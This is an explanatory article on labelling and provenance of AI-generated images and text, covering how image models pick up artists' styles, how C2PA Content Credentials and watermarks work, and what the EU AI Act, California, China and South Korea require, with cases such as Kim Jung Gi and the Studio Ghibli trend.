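# Provenance and labelling of AI-generated media, and the attribution of imitated styles to their sources

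## What a label on an AI-made image can and cannot say

Provenance marking labels an image, recording or text as produced or altered by AI. Some labels are notices for people, and others are signals that only software can read. OpenAI, for example, puts two hidden marks into the images ChatGPT generates, and anyone can check a picture for them by uploading it to the company's website. A positive result means an OpenAI tool probably processed the file. It doesn't identify the painters, photographers and illustrators whose pictures the system learned from, and artists, lawyers and technology companies disagree about whether it should.

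Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what people or programs did to it. Several tools carry all or part of that record. A label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. Content Credentials are signed provenance metadata that a tool attaches to a file under C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content, for instance in tiny shifts of pixel values, that a matching detector can read. A fingerprint is a compact code computed from the content and stored elsewhere, without changing the file, so that software can later match copies to it.

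Style means the visual or verbal features that recur across a creator's works. Source attribution means naming the creators or works that shaped an AI output. People also use "attribution" to mean disclosing that AI was involved, which causes some confusion. *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the CC licences, treats credit to sources, the "AI generated" notice and provenance as related but separate matters.

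### How an image generator picks up a style

Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in August 2022, is a diffusion model, and so are OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The developer of such a model starts from a huge collection of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web. In training, a program takes one image, mixes random noise into it and feeds the spoiled version to the model together with the caption. In outline:

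noisy image = *a* × original image + *b* × random noise

The program varies *a* and *b*, so that sometimes the picture is only a little grainy and sometimes almost nothing of it remains. The model estimates the noise. The program then calculates the error, which is the squared difference between this estimate and the noise it added, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that error slightly smaller. Then it moves on to another image.

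Captions help the model estimate the noise in a picture. A model that links "harbour at dusk" with masts and orange water will estimate the noise in a harbour picture more accurately, so training strengthens such links. An artist's name works like any other word in a caption. If hundreds of captions contain the name, and their pictures share a palette, a way of lighting faces and a kind of line, the model lowers its error by using those features whenever the name appears.

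To make a new picture, the program runs the procedure in reverse. It starts from pure noise, uses the model to estimate the noise given the user's prompt, subtracts some of it, and repeats this, often a few dozen times. Many systems also compare the estimate made with the prompt to one made without it and exaggerate the difference, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Each run starts from different noise, and the user can ask for a subject the artist never drew, so the result usually doesn't match any single work. A match can still happen. Taichi Kakinuma, a Japanese lawyer quoted in Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022), warned that a generator trained only on one artist's images could produce an identical one.

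*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated how often a face or an art style must occur in the training data before a model can imitate it recognisably. For the three models examined, the threshold was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and on whether it was imitating faces or styles. The range is a rough guide because it was estimated without training many models from scratch, which would have cost too much. A model could probably imitate an illustrator with a long career online, but probably not one with forty published drawings, unless somebody trained it further on those drawings.

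Image models are trained without labels that separate a painting's style from its content. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) mapped which regions of a generated image depended on the style words in the prompt and which on the content words. The two were more clearly separated for some prompts and styles than for others. An artist's name in a prompt may therefore add subject matter as well as style. For example, naming an illustrator known for dragons may well produce a dragon.

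The image tool added to ChatGPT in March 2025 is an autoregressive model, which builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Like some other newer generators, it does not work by removing noise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledges that this tool too can produce images that resemble some artists' aesthetics when a user names those artists.

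### Four questions about one picture

A user might ask an image generator for a flooded railway station at night in the style of a living illustrator, then post the result on social media. Such requests are common. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator who has worked for Magic: The Gathering and Dungeons & Dragons, says that people have used his name in prompts more than 400,000 times since September 2022, according to PC Gamer. In this example, the generator accepts the request and marks its files the way OpenAI now does. Someone who comes across the picture might want to know whether AI made it, which system was used, who prompted or edited it, and whose work shaped it.

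The marks do fairly well on the first two. For the current ChatGPT image model, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists both C2PA metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. If either survives, a check on the flooded station will point to an OpenAI tool. That would show that the tool processed the image, but not that AI made it. On its help page, OpenAI warns that a mark does not reveal how much of the content the tool generated, or whether it was editing something the user had uploaded. If the illustrator used ChatGPT to extend the sky in one of her own drawings, the check could give the same result as for the imitation. A missing mark proves even less, since the file may come from a system that doesn't add marks or may have lost them later.

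The marks answer only part of the third question. Content Credentials can record which tool created or processed a file and when, and an editing program that supports the standard can add its own steps. OpenAI's marks leave out the user, the organisation and the prompt, for obvious privacy reasons. As a result, the illustrator's name is not recorded with the picture, even though the user typed it into the prompt and the system had it in plain text when it generated the picture.

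A viewer can learn almost nothing from the marks about whose work shaped the image. Even if she traces them to OpenAI and looks up the model's documentation, the system card describes the training data only in broad categories: publicly available information, information obtained through partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. The illustrator's work may be included, but these categories don't identify individual sources.

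More disclosure would help only to a limited extent. Creative Commons points out that a developer who trains on public web pages may know each page's address but nothing about who made the pictures on it, and that a list of millions of addresses means little to an ordinary reader. Models also aren't designed to store their training data or consult it afterwards, so generating an image doesn't produce a list of the pictures used. Even the prompt would be only partial evidence, because it shows whose style the user wanted but doesn't name the people whose many photographs of platforms, water and night skies also contributed to the image of the flooded station.

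| Instrument | Did AI make it? | Which system? | Who prompted or edited it? | Whose work shaped it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Yes | Only if the notice names it | Not normally | Not normally |
| Content Credentials | Yes, if the tool recorded it | Yes | Edits, where tools record them; a person only if someone adds the name | Not normally |
| Watermark | AI was probably involved | Usually the provider | No | No |
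| Fingerprint | Only if the stored record includes it | Only if the stored record includes it | Only if the stored record includes it | Not normally |
| Source attribution | No | No | No | Yes, as far as anyone knows the sources |

### Kim Jung Gi, Tomer Hanuka and Studio Ghibli

Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean comics artist famous for drawing huge, intricate scenes from memory in front of an audience, died on 3 October 2022, aged 47. Within days, a French former game developer known as 5you released a model that imitated him. According to Nieman Lab, 5you had taken Kim's drawings from Google Images without permission and used them to train Stable Diffusion further. Anyone could type a short prompt and get a battlefield or a food market in Kim's style, accurate apart from some telltale warping. 5you meant the model as an homage, but he also asked its users to credit him. This upset Kim's admirers,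 and 5you received death threats.

In 2023 the New York illustrator Tomer Hanuka found that someone had listed 400 generated images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for NFTs (tradable digital ownership tokens). *The New Art Forgers*, a law review article by Geddes on AI and artistic credit, quotes his complaint that the scheme "uses my identity in a way that I just can't control".

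In March 2025, ChatGPT users began turning memes and family photographs into images in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported in *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* that OpenAI largely encouraged the trend and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture. The company had just introduced a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, but it said that it permitted "broader studio styles". That distinction is hard to apply to Ghibli, because most people associate its look with one living man, its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, then 84. ChatGPT also applied it inconsistently. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some requests for Ghibli images triggered copyright warnings and others went through. OpenAI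 did not answer when O'Brien and Parvini asked whether it had a licence to train on the studio's work.

Geddes distinguishes two wrongs in these cases by whose name the picture carries. If somebody passes off an image from 5you's model as a drawing by Kim, that is misattribution, which means presenting an AI output as the work of a creator who did not make it. Kim's reputation suffers if the image is bad or offensive, his estate may lose sales, and admirers have a harder time finding his real drawings. If the same image circulates under the user's name, or under no name, nobody is lying about Kim, but source attribution is missing (Geddes calls this "non-attribution"). People who have never heard of him will take the style for 5you's invention or the user's, and over the years his part in it will be forgotten.

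Hanuka's case is plainly misattribution. Most of the Ghibli images lacked source attribution, but only mildly, since everybody sharing them knew whose style it was and said so. ChatGPT gave the files C2PA metadata identifying their origin, as OpenAI had promised for every image from the new tool, but that metadata was never meant to credit Ghibli. The same image of the flooded railway station is misattributed if the user posts it with the illustrator's name as the author, and lacks source attribution if the user gives their own name or none.

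Geddes suggests remedying misattribution with a notice that the image is AI-generated, and the missing credit with a statement that the model trained on Kim's works. The notice would help less than it seems to, because a buyer who sees "AI-generated" on a picture sold as Hanuka's can still conclude that Hanuka generated it. Some illustrators do consider using these tools. Haruka Fukui, a manga artist in Tokyo, told Andrew Deck in a Rest of World article, republished by Nieman Lab, that she had thought about AI as an assistant. To protect Hanuka, the notice would have to identify who prompted the image, which current marks mostly don't do.

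Crediting the source of a style also carries a risk. In remarks quoted by PC Gamer, Rutkowski worried that searches for him would fill up with pictures "associated with my name" that he had not made. A credit line reading "style: Greg Rutkowski" on every imitation would add more such pictures to the results. Whoever writes the credit must ensure that nobody reads it as a signature or an endorsement. For ordinary reuse, the CC licences already require users to credit the licensor without suggesting that the licensor endorses the use.

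People who accept all of this still disagree about how much a mark should carry, and there are three main views:

- Marking files as AI-made, and recording which system made them, is the right aim.
- The sources of an imitated style should get credit too.
- Style should stay free of any such duty, as copyright law generally leaves it free for others to use.

Few people hold only one of these views. Geddes wants the US Congress to make AI companies disclose copyrighted training data in the metadata of each output, which puts her close to the second view. Yet in a July 2025 draft of the same article, she defends style imitation as a source of homage and new work, and says that creators should have no legal duty to credit every influence. Creative Commons, whose licences all require attribution, warns that onerous or impractical requirements could stifle legitimate reuse.

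## The case for marking AI-made media, and the laws that require it

People who want a mark to record only that AI made a file, and perhaps which system, usually argue that it would reduce deception. A mother who gets a voice message from her son asking for money needs to know whether software produced it, but the names of the speakers whose recordings trained the software wouldn't help her. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) gives the aim of the EU's rules as "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) adds impersonation, misinformation, fraud and harm to democratic processes. Companies tend to use milder terms. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes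 the SynthID watermark as a tool that helps people understand how content was created and edited.

The company that runs a generator also knows for certain that AI made the output. When ChatGPT returns a new picture, OpenAI can mark the file immediately, which adds little to the cost of generating it. Anyone who tries to tell months later from the picture alone whether AI made it has to guess. Whose work shaped the picture is uncertain even when it is generated. If a company signed its best estimate of the influences alongside the fact that AI made the picture, people might trust both statements less.

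These marks can also leave out people's identities. The European Commission writes that marking and detection focus on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and it tells providers not to process information about the creator for that purpose. A cartoonist who mocks her government can therefore use a generator without leaving her name in every file.

Marking also helps artists. An illustrator who finds a suspicious picture under her name can check whether a generator made it, and the Commission lists rightsholders and other creators among those whom detection should help. These are all good reasons to put an AI mark on every AI-made file. People who want artists credited can accept them, because they don't show that the AI mark should be the only one.

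### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, divides duties between two kinds of organisation. A provider, such as OpenAI, develops an AI system or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer, such as a magazine that illustrates its articles with ChatGPT, uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. The rules on generated content are in the second and fourth paragraphs of Article 50, which also contains some duties with little bearing on style, such as making sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot.

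Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, and to make the output detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Under the European Commission's reading, providers must also make a means of detection available, because a hidden mark that nobody outside the company can check does not satisfy the law. The duty covers files that mix human and AI work, but not source code, very short outputs such as single words, or messages that pass only between machines.

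Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or of changes that leave the user's material substantially as it was. Systems that the law authorises for use against crime are also exempt. The Commission counts spell-checking, removing red-eye and colouring a black-and-white photograph as standard editing. Replacing a face or inserting a person goes beyond it. For edits between a colour correction and a new face, someone has to decide how much change requires a mark, which weakens the claim that AI-made media can be reliably identified when it is generated.

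The test is whether the edit materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style can trigger the duty to mark. For example, a user who has ChatGPT redraw a family photograph as a Studio Ghibli frame should get a marked file, even if every person and object stays in place, although the mark doesn't have to identify the style.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented politician can qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

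People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this. It also says the deployer rules don't cover purely personal, non-professional use, even when somebody posts the deepfake on social media. This is an awkward gap in a law about deception, because a convincing fake can mislead people whether or not its maker earns money from it. The file is still supposed to contain the provider's hidden mark, but a viewer has to suspect something before checking for it.

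When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose that it exists, but in a manner that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work", according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. For example, a film-maker who has made an actor look thirty years younger presumably doesn't need to keep a label over the actor's face.

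The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. The ordinary rule applies if the audience could be unsure what kind of work it is looking at, and the Commission treats a deepfake that is both informative and creative as informative. Its example of something that doesn't qualify is a fake teleshopping clip in which simulated customers promote a product.

Deployers must also label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must examine the substance and check the facts, and the publisher should make the contact details of the responsible person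 or office easy to find. The exception lapses if the publisher lets an AI system substantively rewrite the text after sign-off.

This exception makes sense if the worry is that nobody takes responsibility for the text, but it doesn't help a writer with a recognisable voice. A newspaper could generate a column in a famous columnist's style, have an editor check every fact and print it without a label. A fantasy novel in a living author's style wouldn't need a label either, because the public-interest rule doesn't cover fantasy novels. In both cases, the system's provider would still have to mark the generated text.

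### Dates, fines and the first days of enforcement

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act's timetable. According to the European Commission, the change was a narrow grace period that gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking and detection duty. Providers of newer systems had to comply from the start, and deployers got no extra time for their labels.

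Nobody has to go back and mark images from before 2 August. For text, the publication date counts, so an article that a company generated in July and published in September needs a label unless the editorial exception applies.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT's image tool. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. An illustrator could report a generator for leaving its pictures unmarked, but she couldn't use Article 50 to complain that the pictures don't name her.

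As of 5 December 2026, the later deadline passed three days ago, so it is too soon to judge compliance. The lists of companies that have promised to follow the EU's code of practice give some idea of their intentions.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 sets goals without prescribing technical methods. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a voluntary way to meet those goals. Six independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics, civil society groups and rightsholders. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was adequate. Signatories can cite the code's measures to show a regulator how they comply, while others must show that their own methods are good enough and can expect more questions.

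Under the code, providers should mark most content with at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that one mark may survive where another fails. According to Bristows, another law firm, free-form text and certain closed systems are exempt from the requirement to combine techniques. Fingerprinting and logging are optional.

IPTC (2026), the body that maintains metadata standards for the news industry, sets out several further measures:

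- Providers keep existing metadata marks when a user uploads a file and their system transforms it, as far as that is feasible.
- Their terms of use prohibit users from deliberately stripping the marks.
- The public gets a free way to check a file, through software, an online service or an open standard that others can build on.
- By 2 February 2027, providers connect their detectors, or put a readable signpost in each file, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try every company's tool in turn.

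The last measure may be the most useful, because a viewer who finds the flooded railway station online doesn't know which company's generator produced it, or whose detector to try. IPTC cautions that no existing technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. The code therefore calls for combining techniques and continuing to improve them, so a signatory can comply fully and its marks can still be lost in practice.

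The code leaves some room for information about people and sources. An optional measure encourages providers to put richer provenance details in the signed metadata, and IPTC reads it as support for statements about authorship and rights that publishers choose to add. If a user asks to include personal information, the code recommends keeping it separate from the AI mark. A provider could therefore offer a "style reference" field, and a conscientious user could fill it in, but neither is obliged to. The duty to keep existing marks might also preserve an illustrator's credit in a drawing that somebody uploads, if regulators interpret "markings" broadly. It wouldn't help with drawings used only to train the model.

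Deployers who sign the European Commission's code of practice agree to put a clear icon or label where people will notice it. The EU offers a free icon in three variants. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that these deployers commit to internal processes and staff awareness, in proportion to their size, and to proper policies for the editorial exception. Providers may add a button that lets users put a visible label on an image directly.

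By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, with some signing both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Midjourney, xAI, Stability AI, Amazon and Adobe were not on the list. Companies may comply by other means, and Adobe helped found C2PA, so absence from the list is not strong evidence of non-compliance. But because Midjourney and Stability AI, whose products people have used heavily to imitate artists, are not signatories, regulators will have to look at their methods individually.

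### A cartoon in a living artist's style

Suppose a magazine in Berlin uses ChatGPT to turn the famous photograph of Buzz Aldrin on the moon into a cartoon in the style of a living illustrator. The magazine is a deployer, and the cartoon meets the resemblance part of the deepfake definition because it shows a real person and event. But it doesn't falsely appear authentic, because nobody will mistake it for a photograph. The European Commission lists almost exactly this case, an AI-generated cartoon of an existing image of a historical event, as not being a deepfake. OpenAI must put machine-readable marks in the file, but the magazine doesn't have to add a visible label, and neither company has to name the illustrator.

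The answer may change if the magazine presents the cartoon as the illustrator's new work. The Commission interprets authenticity to include whether content is what it purports to be "in terms of its source or creation process", and it counts artworks among the objects that a deepfake can resemble. An AI-made drawing passed off as a real artist's work seems to fit that description. The Commission's examples don't include such a drawing, so a regulator or court could disagree.

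Its treatment of music gives this reading some support. The Commission lists AI-generated music that resembles "the individual style of existing artists" among the deepfakes that qualify for the lighter artistic rule. It doesn't explain why an imitation of a musician's style should count as a deepfake when the moon cartoon doesn't. The reason may be that listeners can easily mistake an imitation song for a real recording. If so, a very accurate imitation of a painter's style, shown without context, could also count as a deepfake.

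| Case | Provider's hidden mark | Visible label | Artist's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A private user posts the cartoon for fun | Required | Not required | Not required |
| A magazine prints it as its own illustration | Required | Not required, as it isn't a deepfake | Not required |
| A magazine presents it as the artist's new drawing | Required | Probably required, perhaps in the lighter artistic form | Not required |
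| A record label releases a song in a living musician's style | Required | Required, in the lighter form if the work is evidently artistic | Not required |

The case of the illustrator Tomer Hanuka is probably one of false attribution. Whoever offered the pictures for sale would likely count as a professional user, at least if the sales brought in regular income. The law could then require an "AI-generated" label, but buyers wouldn't learn from it that Hanuka had no part in the pictures.

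The rules are harder to apply to someone who does today what 5you did with Kim Jung Gi's drawings in 2022. A person who retrains an existing system and offers the result under their own name becomes the provider of a new system, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover Article 50. But the European Commission treats freely available components, including models, differently from complete AI systems. A hobbyist who uploads only a file of model weights may therefore have no duty to mark anything, though the Commission encourages them to build marking in. Someone who runs a website that lets visitors generate pictures with those weights would have to mark the output.

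The Commission stresses that labelling content as AI-generated doesn't make unlawful content lawful, and that regulators should assess copyright and trademark claims separately. Copyright and related laws determine whether the illustrator has any claim to her style.

### California, China and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the provider must put a hidden disclosure in each file with its own name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. This record is more specific than Article 50 requires. The provider must also give users the option of a visible label and offer the public a free detection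 tool. Much as the Commission did, Californian legislators kept the user's identity out of the results, by barring the tool from revealing personal provenance data.

The law was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026. AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, moved the date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It also requires large online platforms, from 2027, to look for standard provenance data in the files they distribute and show users what they find, and bars them from knowingly stripping that data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let people add provenance data to the pictures they take. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

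China began regulating earlier and requires more. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September that year. Services must put a metadata label in every generated file, with the provider's name or code and a content number. If the content could confuse the public, they must also add a visible or audible label. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and, depending on the evidence, tell viewers that a file is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated.

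China's rules also apply to individuals. Anyone who posts a generated picture must declare it, including hobbyists, whom the EU exempts. A user may ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The authorities can use these records to trace an unlabelled picture to a person, which European regulators were trying to avoid.

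South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a product uses it and must label the output as AI-generated. If a sound, image or video is hard to distinguish from reality, the notice must be clear enough for people to recognise. A softer rule, close to the European one, applies to artistic and creative works. The maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

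| Jurisdiction | Who must act | What they must mark | From when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Providers, and professional users | Hidden marks in audio, images, video and text; visible labels on deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for hidden marks from systems already on the market |
| California | Large providers, then large platforms and device makers | Hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, with visible labels as an option for users | 2 August 2026; platforms from 2027; devices from 2028 |
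| China | Providers, platforms and people who post | Metadata labels in generated files, and visible or audible labels where the content could confuse people | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | Businesses that offer generative AI | Generated output, with a clear notice on realistic content | 22 January 2026 |

All four sets of rules cover AI's role in making media, and three can also help a viewer identify the company or system responsible. California and China require that information, while in the EU it would come from the signed metadata that most providers are likely to use. The rules differ on private users, text and the duties of platforms, but none requires anyone to name an artist whose style the user requested.

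### The training-data summary

The AI Act requires some disclosure about sources under Article 53(1)(d), which obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission describes these rules as complementary to Article 50, which concerns a model's output rather than its training data.

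Providers use the template that the Commission issued in July 2025 to list their main public datasets, give general information about licensed data, and state whether they trained on users' data or on synthetic data. They also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they collected from each, with a lower requirement for small companies. They don't have to list individual works or name their creators. A comparable California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets since January 2026.

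Such a summary is written once for a model and updated as training continues, but it may cover millions of generated pictures. The same summary applies to a picture of a flooded railway station in a living illustrator's style and to a plain diagram of a pump. The duty may not apply to small retrained models, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a person who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining Stable Diffusion on one artist's drawings takes far less than that.

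A good summary can still help the illustrator. If the domain list includes the portfolio site where she has posted for fifteen years, she has reason to think her drawings were in the training data, and she can ask the company about it. She won't find out whether the company kept her pages after filtering, or whether her drawings affected the station.

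## How signed Content Credentials work

The EU's code of practice calls for providers to supply digitally signed metadata. Content Credentials are the obvious way to do this because the C2PA standard is open and free to use. A Content Credential is a manifest, a signed bundle of statements about one file. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a technical specification whose version 2.3 appeared in December 2025, defines the format. C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains to developers and publishers how to apply the newer version 2.4 to AI-made files.

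### Statements, hashes and signatures

The specification's word for a statement is "assertion". One assertion might give the time a program created the image, and another might contain a thumbnail. Another part of the manifest, the claim, lists all the assertions, and the program signs the claim.

To stop anyone from moving the whole manifest to a different picture, one assertion must contain a hash of the file. A hash is a number of fixed length that a program calculates from data of any length. Identical data always gives the same hash, while the slightest change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, one of three methods the standard allows, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Both are 256 bits long, and so is the hash of a two-hour film. According to C2PA, making a different file that matches an existing hash is practically impossible.

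The manifest usually sits inside the image file, so a hash of the whole file would have to cover the hash itself. To avoid this, the program leaves a gap in the file, calculates the hash from everything outside the gap, and then writes the manifest into the gap.

Hashes also hold the manifest together:

picture → its hash goes into an assertion

assertions → their hashes go into the claim

claim + private key → signature

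Suppose somebody changes an assertion to make a generated picture appear to be a photograph. The altered assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they update that hash, the claim no longer matches the signature, and they can't produce a new signature in the signer's name without the signer's private key.

The private key is one of a pair of mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps it secret and publishes the other, the public key. Signing software combines the private key with the claim to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the claim. The method relies on the private key being impractical to work out from the public one.

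A viewer also needs to know whose key it is. The manifest includes a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to, say, OpenAI. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website is genuine. Certificates expire, so the signing software should get a time stamp from an independent service. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

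The signer is normally the company behind the tool. The core standard leaves out the identity of the tool's users to protect their privacy. An extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation document their connection to a file. An illustrator could use it to sign her drawings as hers.

Software that verifies a credential carries out several checks, in any order:

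- The manifest follows the required format.
- The signature fits the claim and the public key.
- The certificate leads back to an authority on a list of trusted ones, and was in date and not revoked when the program signed.
- Every assertion matches its hash in the claim.
- The picture matches its hash in the manifest.

A manifest may count as "Well-Formed", "Valid" or "Trusted", depending on the results of the checks, and each grade includes the requirements of the one before. C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities, and users may add others. Someone who signs with a certificate they made themselves can produce a Valid manifest, but it will be Trusted only if the person checking it has chosen to trust that certificate.

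### From the generator to a website

The picture of the flooded railway station might pass through three programs that all support the standard. First, the generator creates the file. The file's manifest records the action "created", the time, the software's name and a code meaning that AI made the image.

The user then opens the file in an editing program, darkens the water, crops the edges and pastes in a photograph of a train. Signing takes some work, so C2PA recommends that programs do it only at significant moments, such as when the user exports the finished picture. The editing program first verifies the generator's manifest and records the result. It copies that manifest into the new file and adds its own, which lists the generated picture as an "ingredient". An ingredient is an earlier file or other material that went into the current file. The train photograph is a second ingredient,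 and if it has credentials, the program should copy those too.

Finally, the user uploads the picture to a website, which makes a smaller version for phones and adds a third manifest.

| Program | Ingredients | Actions in its manifest | Signer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | None needed | Created | The generator's provider |
| Editing program | The generated picture, as parent; the train, as component | Opened, colour adjusted, cropped, placed | The editing program's maker |
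| Website | The edited picture, as parent | Opened, re-encoded, published | The website or its software supplier |

A viewer can follow the linked manifests back from the published picture to the generator, but she can check only the newest manifest's hash against the picture. The file no longer contains the generator's original pixels, so she can't check the first hash. She has to rely on the editing program's record that the original picture matched its manifest when the user opened the file.

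The tree can also have gaps. If the user crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, and later exports it from one that does, no manifest will record the crop. C2PA regards the later signer as implicitly vouching for the crop, even though the signer's software never had the uncropped version. Users can also tell a program not to copy the earlier manifests.

### What a valid signature proves

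If all the checks succeed, a viewer knows whose key signed the newest manifest, and that neither the manifest nor the picture it covers has changed since. The checks don't show that the manifest's statements are true, and C2PA says explicitly that credentials don't settle whether content is accurate. A photographer could point a credential-enabled camera at a screen showing the flooded station, and the camera would correctly sign the photograph even though the scene in it was false.

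The specification also separates statements that the signer vouches for from statements the program only gathered, such as text a user typed. A seller could type "Tomer Hanuka" into an editing program's author field. If the program handles the entry correctly, the signature protects the name from later alteration, but the program's maker doesn't vouch for it. A website that shows the name next to a "verified" badge could easily mislead buyers into thinking the maker does.

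A program can mark its record of the actions performed on a file as complete. Without that mark, viewers should assume that some actions may be missing. The time recorded for an action also comes from the program without outside verification, whereas the independent time stamp proves that the signature existed by a certain date.

C2PA asks whether people should distrust media without credentials and answers "Maybe", adding that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has them. This advice may be hard to follow once credentials are common. Kaye and Dixon warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the absence of credentials can itself lower trust in a file. An artist who avoids the technology, perhaps to stay anonymous, could then come under suspicion for work she drew by hand.

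### How the standard marks AI-made content

The main AI mark is a field called digitalSourceType. Programs must fill it in whenever they create a new file, whether or not AI was involved. The codes come from IPTC, and four of them matter most here:

| Code | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model created the whole file, without using existing media directly as a main input |
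| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced the file |
| compositeSynthetic | The file combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| humanEdits | A person made the change |

The generator would use the first code for the flooded station. When a user turns a family photograph into a Studio Ghibli frame, the white paper's advice points to the second code, together with an "opened" action that lists the photograph as the parent. The record would then show that the picture did not begin as AI output.

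The white paper doesn't apply the codes consistently, though. In one example, a program uses AI to remove a tree from a picture and records the second code. In another, a program enhances an existing file with AI but records the first code, which is supposed to mean that a model made everything. A website that read the code but ignored the action beside it could label a lightly enhanced photograph as entirely AI-made.

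Programs can also mark which part of a file AI changed. In the tree example, the manifest gives a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, which a website could outline. This could help the illustrator who uses ChatGPT to extend the sky in her own drawing. If the tool recorded the area and the website displayed it, viewers could see that she opened an existing drawing and that AI supplied only the top third. The white paper lets programs omit the area if they don't work with clearly defined regions.

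Version 2.4 adds an optional "AI disclosure" about the model. The disclosure must give the model's type, which may be as vague as "diffusion". The model's name, a link to more information and the degree of human oversight are optional. Code hosted by Google for writing the disclosure offers three levels of oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. None of these fields concerns the artists whose work the model learned from.

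### Prompts, reference images and training data

The standard can also record sources. A program may list anything that went into an AI process as an ingredient with the relationship "inputTo". In one example from the specification, the prompt "pirate with bird on shoulder" appears in the manifest as plain text. A generator could record the prompt for the flooded station in the same way, which would keep the illustrator's name with the picture.

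The white paper calls prompts, settings and reference images "essential provenance information", but it describes its advice as guidance, not requirements. It also warns that prompts can contain personal data and says that tools should get the user's consent before including them. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a sick relative has good reason to refuse. A tool could offer to record only the names of artists in the prompt, though the standard has no dedicated field for them.

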